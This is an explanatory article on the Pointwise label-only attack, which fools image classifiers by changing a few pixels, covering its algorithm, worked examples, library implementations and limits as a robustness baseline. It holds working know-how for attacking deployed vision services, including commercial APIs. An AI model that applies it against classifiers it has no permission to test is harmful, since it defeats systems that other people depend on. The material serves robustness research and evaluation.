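# The Pointwise attack on image classifiers: how it works and how it serves as a baseline

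## Attacks that see only the predicted label

The Pointwise attack takes a picture that an image classifier labels correctly and looks for an altered copy that gets a wrong label but differs from the original in only a few pixels. It needs only to send images to the classifier and read the labels that come back. Schott, Rauber and colleagues introduced it in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), as one of many attacks for testing their own classifier of handwritten digits. Designers of newer attacks of the same kind have used Pointwise as a baseline to compare their methods against.

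### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, called coordinates. A greyscale image has one coordinate per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue.

Most image classifiers today are neural networks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes how these networks produce a label. The network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every class. A function called softmax then converts the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people usually read as probabilities. The label is the class with the largest number.

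An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a classifier mislabel it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) describes a network that correctly recognises a tiger cat but labels the same picture a bus after slight changes to the pixel values. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks have this weakness. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), still lists designing accurate models that resist such attacks as an open problem.

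An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. For example, making a classifier mistake a stop sign for anything else is an untargeted attack, and making it report a 200 km/h speed limit is a targeted one. Targeted attacks are usually much harder because fewer labels count as success: with 1,000 classes, 999 labels do in an untargeted attack and only one does in a targeted attack. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for image x, y the correct label and t the target label. A changed image x′ is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ y in the untargeted case, or if f(x′) = t in the targeted case.

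### Three levels of access

How an attacker searches for x′ depends on what information the classifier returns. Suppose a network assigns a photograph scores of 0.80 for "tiger cat" and 0.15 for "bus", and the attacker wants to know whether brightening one pixel would help.

An attacker who has access to the network itself can compute the gradient, which measures how fast the scores rise or fall as each coordinate changes. One backward pass computes this for every coordinate, so the attacker knows which pixels matter and in which direction to push them before changing the image.

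Other attackers can only send images in and read the scores. They brighten the pixel, send the new image and find that the score for "tiger cat" has dropped from 0.80 to 0.79. This drop measures the effect of only one pixel, so they have to repeat the test on other pixels to estimate the gradient, which takes many more images.

An attacker who sees only the label and gets "tiger cat" both before and after changing a pixel can't tell whether the change helped, hurt or did nothing.

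Brendel and colleagues named these three kinds of attack gradient-based, score-based and decision-based. They also list a fourth, transfer-based, in which the attacker trains a substitute network and hopes that images that fool it will also fool the real one. Many papers use "hard-label" instead of "decision-based". NIST groups score-based and decision-based attacks as "black-box" because in both the attacker works only through queries. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sends one image per query and receives one label.

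The label-only setting has changed little. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still assumes an attacker who gets the top label from a source such as an online service and has no access to the model's architecture, parameters, gradients or probabilities. Brendel and colleagues argued that attackers of deployed systems usually face this setting. They tested their attack on two of Clarifai's commercial models, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, giving it only the name of the top match.

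### Why a label gives no sign of progress

The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit among the other classes. The predicted label is right while the margin is positive and wrong once it falls below zero. An attacker who can read logits might see the margin fall from 2.0 to 1.9 to 1.7 and know that the search is heading the right way. An attacker who sees only labels learns just the sign of the margin, so a margin of 2.0 looks the same as one of 0.01.

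Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, plotted the quantity an attacker wants to reduce for a small three-layer network, computed first from logits and then from labels. The logits give a continuous surface with slopes to follow, while the labels give a step function that is flat except for a sudden drop at the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. The usual way to estimate a slope is to nudge a coordinate and divide the change in output by the size of the nudge, but on the step function this returns zero almost everywhere. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) notes that a small change to an image affects the label only when the image is already right next to the boundary.

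Cheng and colleagues pick a direction away from the original image and use a series of queries to find the point along it where the label changes. The distance to that point is a real number that usually varies smoothly with the direction, so ordinary optimisation methods can work on it. Measuring each distance takes several queries, though.

An attacker can also start from an image that is already adversarial, however badly distorted, and work back towards the original. The attacker has both images, so they can measure progress by computing the distance between them, without querying the model. They need the predicted label only to confirm after each step that the image is still adversarial. Pointwise works this way, as does the earlier Boundary Attack.

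### Three ways to measure a change

What counts as a small change depends on the distance. The literature mostly uses three:

- The L0 distance is the number of positions at which the two images differ.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean one: square every difference, add up the squares and take the square root.
- The L∞ distance is the largest single difference.

Take a greyscale image of four pixels with the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and change it in two ways.

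| Changed image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 (one pixel, by 0.8) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 (every pixel, by 0.1) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first change is four times smaller than the second in L0 distance, but four times larger in L2 and eight times larger in L∞. Sparse attacks aim for a small L0 distance and typically leave a few conspicuous pixels in an otherwise unchanged image. Dense attacks aim for a small L2 or L∞ distance and spread a faint disturbance over the whole image. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for all three distances, declined to say which comes closest to human perception. For colour images, some papers measure L0 by counting changed pixels and others by counting changed coordinates.

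### The problem, and why nobody solves it exactly

Pointwise and its successors all address the same problem, which Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, state in roughly this form:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₀ subject to x′ being adversarial.

The double bars with the small zero stand for the L0 distance. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition, a fixed limit on the number of queries.

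Trying every single pixel, then every pair, then every set of three, until the attack succeeds would take too many attempts to be practical. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard size for classifiers trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, has 50,176 pixels. These form about 1.3 billion pairs and 21 trillion sets of three, and the attacker must also choose new values for the pixels in each set. Zhou and colleagues reduce the problem by fixing a starting image and choosing only which of its changed coordinates to restore to their original values. With n changed coordinates, that still leaves 2ⁿ combinations. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels in which every coordinate has changed, 2ⁿ has 925 digits.

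There is strong theoretical reason to doubt that any method can avoid all this counting for neural networks in general. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers whose inputs are all zeros and ones, and asked whether flipping at most k inputs can change the output. This is easy to answer for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. Each flip shifts the sum by a fixed amount whatever the other inputs are, so one can rank the flips by their effect, make the best k and check the output. In a network with several layers, the effect of one flip can depend on the others, so ranking them separately can miss the best combination. Barceló and colleagues proved that the question is then NP-complete by showing that it includes, as a special case, a known hard problem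 called vertex cover, which is to find a small set of nodes that touches every edge of a graph. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Finding a change that is close to the smallest may also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest adversarial change, where n is the number of neurons. The theorem is about the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences), so at most it suggests that the same is true for L0.

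Both theorems are about the worst case, so the problem may still be easy for a particular network and image. But they also assume that the solver can read every weight in the network, which a label-only attacker can't do. An attacker who knows nothing about the classifier can't determine one image's label from another's, and can be certain that no smaller change works only by testing every smaller change. Practical attacks are therefore heuristics that look for a small change without guaranteeing that it is the smallest.

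### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, who later created Pointwise with Schott, built the Boundary Attack, a decision-based attack that works on large photographs. For an untargeted attack, it draws random pixel values until they form an adversarial image. For a targeted attack, it starts from any picture that the classifier places in the target class. It then repeatedly takes a random sideways step, which keeps the image at the same distance from the original, and, if that succeeds, a short inward step towards the original. It checks the predicted label after each step and keeps the step only if the image is still adversarial. It also adjusts its step sizes, shortening the sideways steps if far fewer than half of them stay adversarial and the inward steps if they fail too often. It has converged when the inward step has shrunk to almost zero.

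The Boundary Attack's results were close to those of attacks with full access to the model. On ResNet-50, its median squared L2 distance, averaged over coordinates, was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, which also uses gradients. However, it needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Most of the Boundary Attack's queries go into the last refinements. In one example, the mean squared difference from the original image fell from 0.14 to under 0.0001 within 5,601 queries.

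The Boundary Attack also worked on networks trained with defensive distillation, where a simple gradient attack found nothing. This training method had seemed to make networks robust but had only made their gradients vanish. With distillation, the changes the Boundary Attack found to fool the digit classifier were only slightly larger than without it. So label-only attacks are of interest even to people who can compute the model's gradients.

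The Boundary Attack, however, is of little use for minimizing the L0 distance. Its sideways step adds a random number to every coordinate, and its inward step shrinks the differences without removing them. Halving every difference halves the L2 distance but doesn't change the L0 distance, so the final image differs from the original in nearly every pixel.

Vo and colleagues tried trimming the changes made by HopSkipJump, a more query-efficient descendant of the Boundary Attack. After each round, they kept only as many changed pixels as the wrong label seemed to require and restored the rest. In targeted attacks on 100 pairs of small colour images, the average share of the image that was changed rose from 82% after 500 queries to 94% after 20,000, because each new round of the dense attack disturbs the whole image again. An attack meant to change few pixels has to reduce the number of changed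 pixels directly, which Pointwise does by resetting them one at a time.

### How researchers score these attacks

Comparisons of decision-based sparse attacks usually use a few numbers, one of which is the query budget, the largest number of queries an attack may use on one image. On small images, for instance, Zhou and colleagues allow 500 queries for untargeted attacks and 2,000 for targeted ones, and they allow ten times as many on ImageNet. Vo and colleagues explain that the budget matters because queries take time and money, and because a service that detects a long run of nearly identical images may block the sender.

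Sparsity is the L0 distance divided by the size of the image. In one example from Vo and colleagues, changing 78 of 50,176 pixels, a sparsity of about 0.0016, makes a classifier label a traffic light as a street sign. The term can be confusing because a lower value means fewer changes and so a sparser result. Vo and colleagues themselves in one place praise their attack for reaching an "extremely high sparsity" when the value is very low.

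An attack that starts from an adversarial image always ends with one, so its attack success rate would always be 100% without some further condition. Researchers therefore set a sparsity threshold and count the share of test images on which the attack gets below it within the budget. Suppose an attack ends at sparsities of 0.001, 0.003, 0.004, 0.02 and 0.6 on five images. Its success rate is 60% at a threshold of 0.005 and 80% at a threshold of 0.05. The median sparsity is 0.004, but the mean is about 0.13 because of the one image on which the attack made almost no progress. Vo and colleagues mostly report medians because means are sensitive to such outliers.

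## The algorithm, step by step

Schott and colleagues describe the Pointwise procedure in a few lines. Written out in full, with x for the original image and z for the image the attack is working on, it looks like this:

1. Copy x to z and add salt-and-pepper noise to z, more and more of it, until the model gives z a wrong label.
2. List every position at which z differs from x, in random order.
3. Go through the list. At each position i:
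   - remember the value zᵢ and replace it with the original value xᵢ;
   - send z to the model;
   - if z is still adversarial, keep the reset; if not, put the remembered value back.
4. If step 3 kept at least one reset, return to step 2. If it kept none, stop and output z.

Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels fully black or fully white. The method is greedy because it accepts every reset that works when tested and never undoes one. The original paper doesn't specify the order in which the method visits pixels. MindArmour, an attack library from Huawei, shuffles the order (Huawei, *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.pointwise_attack*, 2019).

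### What stays true throughout

From the end of step 1 onwards, z is adversarial after every visit, and its L0 distance from x never rises. Both facts follow from step 3. The attack keeps a reset only if the model has just given the new image a wrong label, and otherwise it goes back to the previous image, which had already passed the same test. A kept reset lowers the number of changes by one, and a rejected reset leaves it as it was. (This assumes that the classifier always gives the same image the same label.)

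An attacker can therefore stop at any visit, for instance when the query budget runs out, and still have a valid adversarial image. Otherwise, the attack ends by itself after at most n passes, where n is the number of changes at the start. Every pass except the last removes at least one change, and at least one change must remain because the original image isn't adversarial.

In the last pass, every reset fails and z stays the same, so the attack has tested each remaining change against the image it outputs. The output is therefore single-reset minimal, meaning that resetting any one of the remaining changes would stop it from being adversarial. A sparser adversarial image may still exist.

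The procedure works with any yes-or-no definition of "adversarial", including the targeted one. In semantic segmentation, a model labels each pixel, so an attack can succeed in one part of the image and fail in another. To run Pointwise on such models, *SegPAR* (2026) sets a threshold for a measure called the success ratio and removes a change only if the ratio stays at or above the threshold.

### A worked example

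Suppose the noise has changed six pixels, and each change pushes the classifier towards the wrong label by a fixed amount: 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. The negative number means that the last change favours the correct label. The label is wrong as long as the pushes add up to more than 1.05. The attacker sees only the label, not these numbers. For simplicity, the attack visits the pixels in the order given instead of shuffling them.

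With all six changes in place, the sum is 2.4.

| Pass | Query | Pixel tried | Sum without it | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | wrong | reset |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | correct | stays changed |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | correct | stays changed |
| 1 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | wrong | reset |
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | correct | stays changed |
| 1 | 6 | −0.1 | 1.3 | wrong | reset |
| 2 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | correct | stays changed |
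| 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | correct | stays changed |
| 2 | 9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | wrong | reset |
| 3 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | correct | stays changed |
| 3 | 11 | 0.5 | 0.6 | correct | stays changed |

The attack stops after three passes and 11 queries, with only the pixels worth 0.6 and 0.5 still changed.

The 0.2 pixel shows why one pass isn't enough. In the first pass, resetting it would lower the sum from 1.2 to 1.0, which is too low, so the attack leaves it alone. The attack then resets the −0.1 pixel, which had favored the correct label, and the sum rises to 1.3. In the second pass, the attack can reset the 0.2 pixel because the sum only falls to 1.1.

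If all six pushes had been positive, the second pass would have reset no more pixels. Each reset would have lowered the sum, so a pixel that the attack couldn't reset earlier would be even harder to reset later. Further passes help only because some changes push against the wrong label or, in a real network, because the effect of one change depends on which others are present.

### Where the attack starts

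Noise is a convenient starting point for an untargeted attack because any wrong label counts as a success. Schott and colleagues released Pointwise as part of Foolbox, a Python library of attacks that Rauber, Brendel and Bethge had published a year earlier. The library's salt-and-pepper attack tries 100 noise levels by default, from no noise to the maximum, according to the *Decision-based attacks* page of the Foolbox 2.3 manual.

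Noise is unlikely to produce a specific target label, so a targeted attack usually starts from a real image of the target class, as the Boundary Attack does. If the target is "dog", the attacker takes a photograph of a dog, checks that the model labels it "dog", and then replaces its pixels one by one with those of the original cat picture as long as the label remains "dog". Zhou and colleagues count the initial check as one query.

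In Foolbox 2.3, users can pass in such an image, and the manual recommends this especially for targeted attacks. The current version of Foolbox also has an attack that draws random images from a dataset until it finds an adversarial one for every input, and Pointwise can start from those images. MindArmour uses salt-and-pepper noise by default, even for targeted attacks. If the noise never produces the target label, the code reports a failure without trying any resets, so it is better to supply a different starting method for targeted attacks.

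The starting image also limits what the attack can find, because each coordinate of the result takes its value from either the original image or the starting image. The remaining changes are black and white specks if the attack started from noise, or scattered pieces of a dog photograph if it started from one.

If an attack on a 32 by 32 colour picture of a cat starts from an unrelated photograph of a dog, nearly all of the 3,072 coordinates are changed at the start, whereas noise may flip the label after altering only some of the pixels. An attacker can reduce the number by pasting only a patch of the dog photograph onto the cat picture, if the patch is enough to produce the target label.

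With colour images, it also matters whether the attack resets whole pixels or individual colour values. Foolbox and MindArmour both treat each coordinate separately, although the current Foolbox noise attack by default changes all three coordinates of a pixel together. Suppose noise has turned a pixel from (0.2, 0.5, 0.7) to white, (1, 1, 1), and Pointwise can reset only the red value. The pixel is now (0.2, 1, 1), so two coordinates are changed instead of three, but the pixel still counts as changed. As Zhou and colleagues point out, sparsity is the same in pixels and in coordinates if the colour values of each pixel are always changed or restored together. Pointwise doesn't guarantee this when it resets coordinates separately, so its sparsity can look better in coordinates than in pixels.

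### Running the attack ten times

The noise and the order of visits are random, so two runs on the same image can end with different numbers of changed pixels. In the example above, if the attack had visited the pixels worth −0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 first, it would have reset all three and then been stuck with three changed pixels, worth 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, instead of two.

A simple remedy is to run the attack several times and keep the result with the fewest changes. Schott and colleagues label their L0 results for Pointwise "10x". Their paper doesn't explain the label, but it most likely means ten runs per image with the best one kept, because the researchers also took the best result for each image across all their attacks. They did so because an attack can only give an upper bound on the smallest adversarial change. If one run changes 12 pixels and another changes 9, the smallest change is at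 most 9.

If a single run has a 20% chance of reaching the best result that Pointwise can find for an image, ten independent runs have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of reaching it at least once, but they use about ten times as many queries. This may not matter when evaluating one's own model, but under a fixed query limit, a ten-run result isn't comparable with a single-run result. When the attack always starts from the same real image, the runs differ only in the order of visits. Changing the starting image too gives more variety.

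Older versions of Foolbox also have a default of ten repetitions, but it applies only to the salt-and-pepper attack's search for a noisy image, as the *Decision-based attacks* page for version 1.8 shows. It doesn't make Pointwise run ten times.

### The binary search on the remaining values

Once no more resets are possible, an implementation can still move the remaining values closer to the original ones. Suppose a pixel value was 0.2 in the original image and is now 1.0, and resetting it restores the correct label. The label must change somewhere between 0.2 and 1.0. A binary search first tries the midpoint, 0.6. If the image is still adversarial, the search continues between 0.2 and 0.6, and otherwise between 0.6 and 1.0. MindArmour runs ten of these steps per coordinate by default, which narrows a gap of 0.8 to less than 0.001.

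If the label changes at 0.47, the search ends just above that value. The pixel's contribution to the squared L2 distance falls from 0.64 to about 0.07, but the L0 distance stays the same because the pixel still counts as changed.

Schott and colleagues also evaluated Pointwise in L2 distance. On an ordinary digit classifier, it did much worse than the Boundary Attack, with a median distance of 3.4 compared with 1.2. On a version of the network that first rounds every pixel to black or white, it did better, with 1.9 compared with 3.3. Rounding probably explains the difference. A change affects this network only if it moves a pixel across 0.5, so the many tiny changes that the Boundary Attack relies on have no effect. Pointwise adjusts pixels individually, so it can leave most of them unchanged and move the others just across the threshold.

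These extra queries are wasted if only the number of changed pixels matters. The current Foolbox version lets users turn off the binary search, which is on by default. The manuals for versions 1.8 and 2.3 list no such option, and MindArmour requires at least one search step per coordinate.

### How the implementations differ

Two implementations of Pointwise can return quite different results. In the pseudocode above, the attack continues down its list after a successful reset. MindArmour instead reshuffles all the positions and starts a new scan, so it often retests pixels that have just failed. On the six-pixel example, with the order again fixed for simplicity, it would need 13 queries instead of 11 and five scans instead of three, but would end with the same two pixels.

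More seriously, the restarts limit how many coordinates MindArmour can reset. Each scan ends at the first success, and MindArmour allows 1,000 scans by default, so the reset stage can make at most 1,000 resets. The binary-search stage also tries full resets and has the same limit, so the two stages together can reset at most 2,000 coordinates.

This limit doesn't matter for greyscale digits of 28 by 28 pixels, which have only 784 pixels to reset. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and if the attack starts from a real image that differs from the original in all of them, at least 1,072 (35%) will stay changed. At 224 by 224 pixels, there are 150,528 coordinates and at least 98.7% stay changed. The default settings can therefore make Pointwise look almost ineffective on ImageNet photographs because the program runs out of scans, but raising the limit solves this.

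Huawei's code also ends a stage early if the image is close enough to the original in L2 distance. After each scan, it divides the squared L2 distance by the square root of the number of coordinates and stops if the result is 0.01 or less. This is a poor rule for an attack meant to minimize L0 distance. For example, a dense attack might produce a starting image of 224 by 224 pixels in which every coordinate is off by 0.005. The result would be 0.0097, so the reset stage would end after one scan with nearly every coordinate still changed. Salt-and-pepper noise is less likely to trigger the rule because its changes are large.

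The binary-search stage also contains a mistake. The code tests full resets on a working copy of the image, but when one fails, it doesn't restore the old value in the copy. Later tests then run on an image with an extra reset, so the code may accept a change based on the label of a slightly different image. From this point, the current image is no longer guaranteed to be adversarial. The function reports success regardless, so users should run the final image through the model again and check the label.

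Foolbox 2.4 moved the attack into a part of the library called "v1", according to that version's *Decision-based attacks* page. The list of attacks for version 3.0.2 doesn't include Pointwise. The attack returned in March 2022 with version 3.3.2, whose release notes list it as a new feature (Foolbox, 2022). In between, researchers who wanted to compare their attacks with Pointwise had to use an older version of Foolbox, another library or their own code.

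The manuals from version 1.8 to the current one describe Pointwise in the same single sentence, as a binary search between each coordinate's adversarial and original values. This description omits the resets, which are the only step that reduces the L0 distance. The manuals also don't specify whether a scan restarts after a successful reset. Researchers who publish query counts for Pointwise should therefore report the library, version, iteration limit, and number of runs they used.

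### Attacks that use gradients to choose pixels

Resetting pixels until only a few changes remain was not a new idea in 2018. Carlini and Wagner had already built an L0 attack that starts with every pixel and removes them one by one. It needs full access to the network, though, and works as follows:

1. Run a gradient-based L2 attack that may change only the pixels in an allowed set, which at first contains all of them.
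2. For each pixel, multiply the size of its change by the gradient at that pixel. This estimates how much the change contributes to the wrong label.
3. Remove the pixel that appears to matter least from the allowed set, so that it keeps its original value from then on.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack no longer finds an adversarial image.

Carlini and Wagner's attack resets the least useful pixel, while Pointwise resets the first one it tries that leaves the image adversarial. In the six-pixel example, Pointwise reset the most useful pixel, which contributed 0.9, on its first query. An attack with access to the contributions would have reset the −0.1 pixel first, then the 0.2 pixel, and kept the 0.9 pixel to the end. When Carlini and Wagner instead chose the pixel with the smallest change, without using the gradient, their attack ended up changing 1.5 times as many pixels.

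Carlini and Wagner's attack recalculates the values of the remaining pixels after each removal, so these can change further to make up for the lost one. Pointwise leaves the other values as they were in the starting image. If two grey pixels are just enough to fool a classifier, Pointwise has to keep both, even if one of them would be enough on its own in pure white. Carlini and Wagner's attack might find the white pixel. They describe the set of pixels it finds as minimal, but possibly not the smallest that would work, and the same caution applies to Pointwise.

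The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) works in the opposite direction, starting with the unchanged image and adding changes. At each step, it uses gradients to look for a pair of pixels that would raise the target class's score while lowering the combined score of the other classes. It sets those pixels to their lowest or highest value and repeats the process until the label flips or it has changed too many pixels.

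Carlini and Wagner compared JSMA with their own attack, using randomly chosen target classes. On handwritten digits, JSMA changed 56 pixels on average and theirs changed 16. On small colour photographs, the averages were 58 and 13. They couldn't run JSMA on ImageNet because it would have to examine about 2³⁶ pairs at every step. Some of the gap may arise because JSMA adds changes while their attack removes them, but the two attacks also choose pixel values differently, so the comparison doesn't show that removing changes is better in general.

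*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) divides most earlier black-box L0 attacks, which work without gradients, into those that enlarge a small set of changed pixels and those that start with an already adversarial image and reduce the set. The attack it proposes first tests changes to single pixels. It sets each pixel in turn to each of the eight colours in which red, green and blue are either 0 or 1, and uses the model's scores to find the most promising changes. An image of 32 by 32 pixels requires 8,192 test images.

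With labels alone, an attacker would usually receive the correct label 8,192 times. In Pointwise, even the first reset shows whether the change at that pixel can be removed or is needed for now to keep the image misclassified.

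## Why the result is sparse but not always the sparsest

When Pointwise finishes, resetting any single remaining change would stop the image from being adversarial. A much sparser adversarial image may still exist, because the attack tests resets only one at a time, may discard a useful pixel early on, and can only keep pixels that already differ from the original in the starting image.

### What a completed run guarantees

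The output of a completed run is single-reset minimal because the last pass tests every remaining change on the image the attack returns, and every reset fails. Failures in earlier passes don't guarantee this, because the attack may have altered the image since then. A run that exhausts its query budget before completing the last pass returns an adversarial image that may not be single-reset minimal. In Zhou and colleagues' targeted tests on ImageNet, Pointwise had a median sparsity of about 0.66 after 20,000 queries, or roughly 33,000 changed pixels, so the last pass alone would have exceeded the budget. The scan limit and the early stopping rule in Huawei's code can also end a run before the last pass is complete.

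The guarantee has other limits:

- It covers only the unit that the attack resets. If the attack resets single coordinates, resetting a whole colour pixel might still work, since that can mean resetting three coordinates at once.
- It applies to the image as it stands before any binary search on the remaining values. Moving one value closer to the original usually makes the wrong label less secure, but in a neural network it can also make another reset possible. Only a further pass of failed resets would rule this out.
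- It assumes that the same image always gets the same label. Some defences deliberately randomise the input or the network's internal values, as Schott and colleagues note, and a reset that failed once might then succeed on a second try.

Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based L0 attack checks less than the Pointwise attack before it stops. It ends as soon as it fails to find an adversarial image without changing the pixel it ranks as least useful, and it doesn't then try leaving any of the others unchanged.

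### Three meanings of "minimal"

An adversarial image can be minimal in three senses:

- It is single-reset minimal if resetting any one remaining change stops it from being adversarial.
- It is subset-minimal if resetting any combination of the remaining changes does so. In other words, no smaller subset of the changes is enough.
- It is the smallest if no adversarial image at all has a lower L0 distance from the original.

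The sparsest adversarial image is always subset-minimal, because if any combination of resets left it adversarial, the result would be sparser. A subset-minimal image is always single-reset minimal, because a single reset counts as a combination. But an image can be single-reset minimal without being subset-minimal, or subset-minimal without being the sparsest.

The three properties take very different numbers of queries to check. Suppose an attack on a greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels ends with nine changed pixels. Checking that the result is single-reset minimal takes nine queries. Checking that it is subset-minimal takes up to 2⁹ − 2 = 510, since the attacker already knows the labels for resetting nothing and resetting everything. That is feasible here, but with 30 changed pixels the maximum would be over a billion. To show by testing that nine is the smallest possible number, the attacker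 would have to rule out every image with eight or fewer changed pixels, and with 256 grey levels there are about 6 × 10³⁷ of them.

### When single resets are enough

A single-reset minimal image is also subset-minimal if, whenever some of its changes are enough to make the image adversarial, adding more of them keeps it adversarial.

If a smaller subset S of the remaining changes were enough to make the image adversarial, resetting a single change outside S would leave it adversarial, because the image would still contain all of S. But in the last pass, no single reset left the image adversarial, so no such subset can exist.

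The six-pixel example in the previous section didn't meet this condition at first, because one of the pushes was negative, but Pointwise still reached a subset-minimal result. When each change adds a fixed push and the label depends only on whether the total exceeds a threshold, resetting a negative push raises the total and so keeps the image misclassified. Pointwise therefore removes all the negative pushes, and the condition holds for the remaining changes.

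### When only a joint reset works

In a real network, the effect of one change can depend on another. Suppose noise has turned three black pixels, A, B and C, white. Pixel A adds 1.2 to the total score for the wrong label, and the classifier gives the wrong label as long as that total exceeds 1.05. B and C are neighbours and have no effect when they are the same colour. But if one is white and the other black, the network detects an edge between them, which counts as evidence for the correct label and lowers the total by 0.5.

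| Pixels still changed | Push from A | Effect of the edge | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | wrong |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | correct |
| A and C | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | correct |
| A and B | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | correct |
| A | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | wrong |

Pointwise can't reset any one of the three pixels without losing the misclassification, so it stops with all three changed, even though changing A alone would be enough to fool the classifier. The order in which it visits the pixels makes no difference. To leave only A changed, it would have to reset B and C in the same query, as attacks that reset groups of pixels sometimes do.

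A single-reset minimal result can have arbitrarily many more changed pixels than the smallest one. With 20 such pairs in the image, Pointwise would stop with 41 changed pixels when changing one would be enough.

### Why the order of resets matters

Pointwise can also miss the smallest subset when every change pushes in the same direction and none interact. Suppose five changed pixels have pushes of 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, for a starting total of 2.3, and the threshold is again 1.05. The table shows the first pass for two orders.

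| Visit | 0.9 first: pixel tried | Sum without it | Result | 0.9 last: pixel tried | Sum without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | reset | 0.4 | 1.9 | reset |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | stays changed | 0.4 | 1.5 | reset |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | stays changed | 0.4 | 1.1 | reset |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | stays changed | 0.2 | 0.9 | stays changed |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | reset | 0.9 | 0.2 | stays changed |

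If the attack visits the 0.9 pixel first, it ends with three changed pixels, each worth 0.4. If it visits that pixel last, it ends with two, worth 0.9 and 0.2. A second pass changes nothing in either case. Both results are subset-minimal, but only the second has the fewest changes possible with these five pixels.

The first order leaves more changes than necessary because the attack resets its strongest pixel while the others can still make up for it, and then has to keep all three of the 0.4 pixels changed. When the pushes are fixed and positive, resetting the weakest pixels first always leaves the fewest changes. But an attacker who sees only labels doesn't know which pixels are weakest. The size of each change might help identify them, but on black-and-white digits, salt-and-pepper noise changes nearly every affected pixel by the same amount.

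There seem to be no published measurements of how much the order alone affects Pointwise's results. Zhou and colleagues come closest, with tests of three ordering rules in their own attack, which resets groups of coordinates. They ran 100 targeted attacks on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, using the same starting images for each rule and 2,000 queries per image:

| Which coordinates the attack tries first | Median number of coordinates still changed |
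|---|---|
| Those with the smallest changes | 173 |
| Those with the largest changes | 301 |
| Those whose earlier resets succeeded most often | 28 |

The order isn't the only cause of these large differences. The rules also form the groups differently, and the query budget may have stopped some runs before they finished. A rule can therefore do well here because it removes changes faster, even if another rule would end with as few changes given enough queries.

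### What repeated runs can fix

In the five-pixel example, the attack resets the 0.9 pixel only if it visits that pixel before any of the three 0.4 pixels. This happens in a quarter of random orders and leaves three changed pixels, so a single run has a 75% chance of ending with two. The chance that ten runs all end with three is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million.

If adding more changes to an adversarial image never stops it from being adversarial, repeated runs can find M, the smallest subset of the starting changes that keeps the image adversarial. A run that visits all the other changes first will reset every one of them, because the image still contains M and so stays adversarial. The attack then ends with exactly M. With many starting changes, however, the orders that lead to M may be so rare that ten runs are unlikely to include one.

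Where extra changes can undo a flip, there may be no order of resetting pixels that leads to the sparsest result. In the example with the edge, every run from the same starting image ends with three changed pixels. Agreement among ten runs is therefore only weak evidence that they have found the sparsest result.

Published results don't show how much repeating the attack helps. Schott and colleagues report L0 distances only for the "10x" version of Pointwise, and *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* also uses ten restarts. Neither paper gives results for a single run or the spread between runs.

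### What the starting image rules out

Let s be the starting image. Zhou and colleagues write every image that an attack can reach by resets alone in this form:

zᵢ = xᵢ + rᵢ(sᵢ − xᵢ), where each rᵢ is 0 or 1.

Before its final binary search, Pointwise can only set each value to the one in the original image x or the one in the starting image s. It can never change a pixel that is the same in both, and if s changes a gray pixel to black, the attack can't try white. Even a perfect search would therefore find only the smallest subset of the starting changes that still fools the classifier. A sparser adversarial image might use other pixels or other values. The binary search doesn't remove this limit, because it only moves the remaining changed values back towards the original.

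Starting from salt-and-pepper noise restricts the attack differently from starting from a photograph of the target class. On Schott and colleagues' ordinary digit classifier, noise alone needed to change a median of 44 of the 784 pixels, so a run from such an image has only a few dozen pixels to choose from. But those pixels are fully black or white, which often helps when the aim is to change as few pixels as possible.

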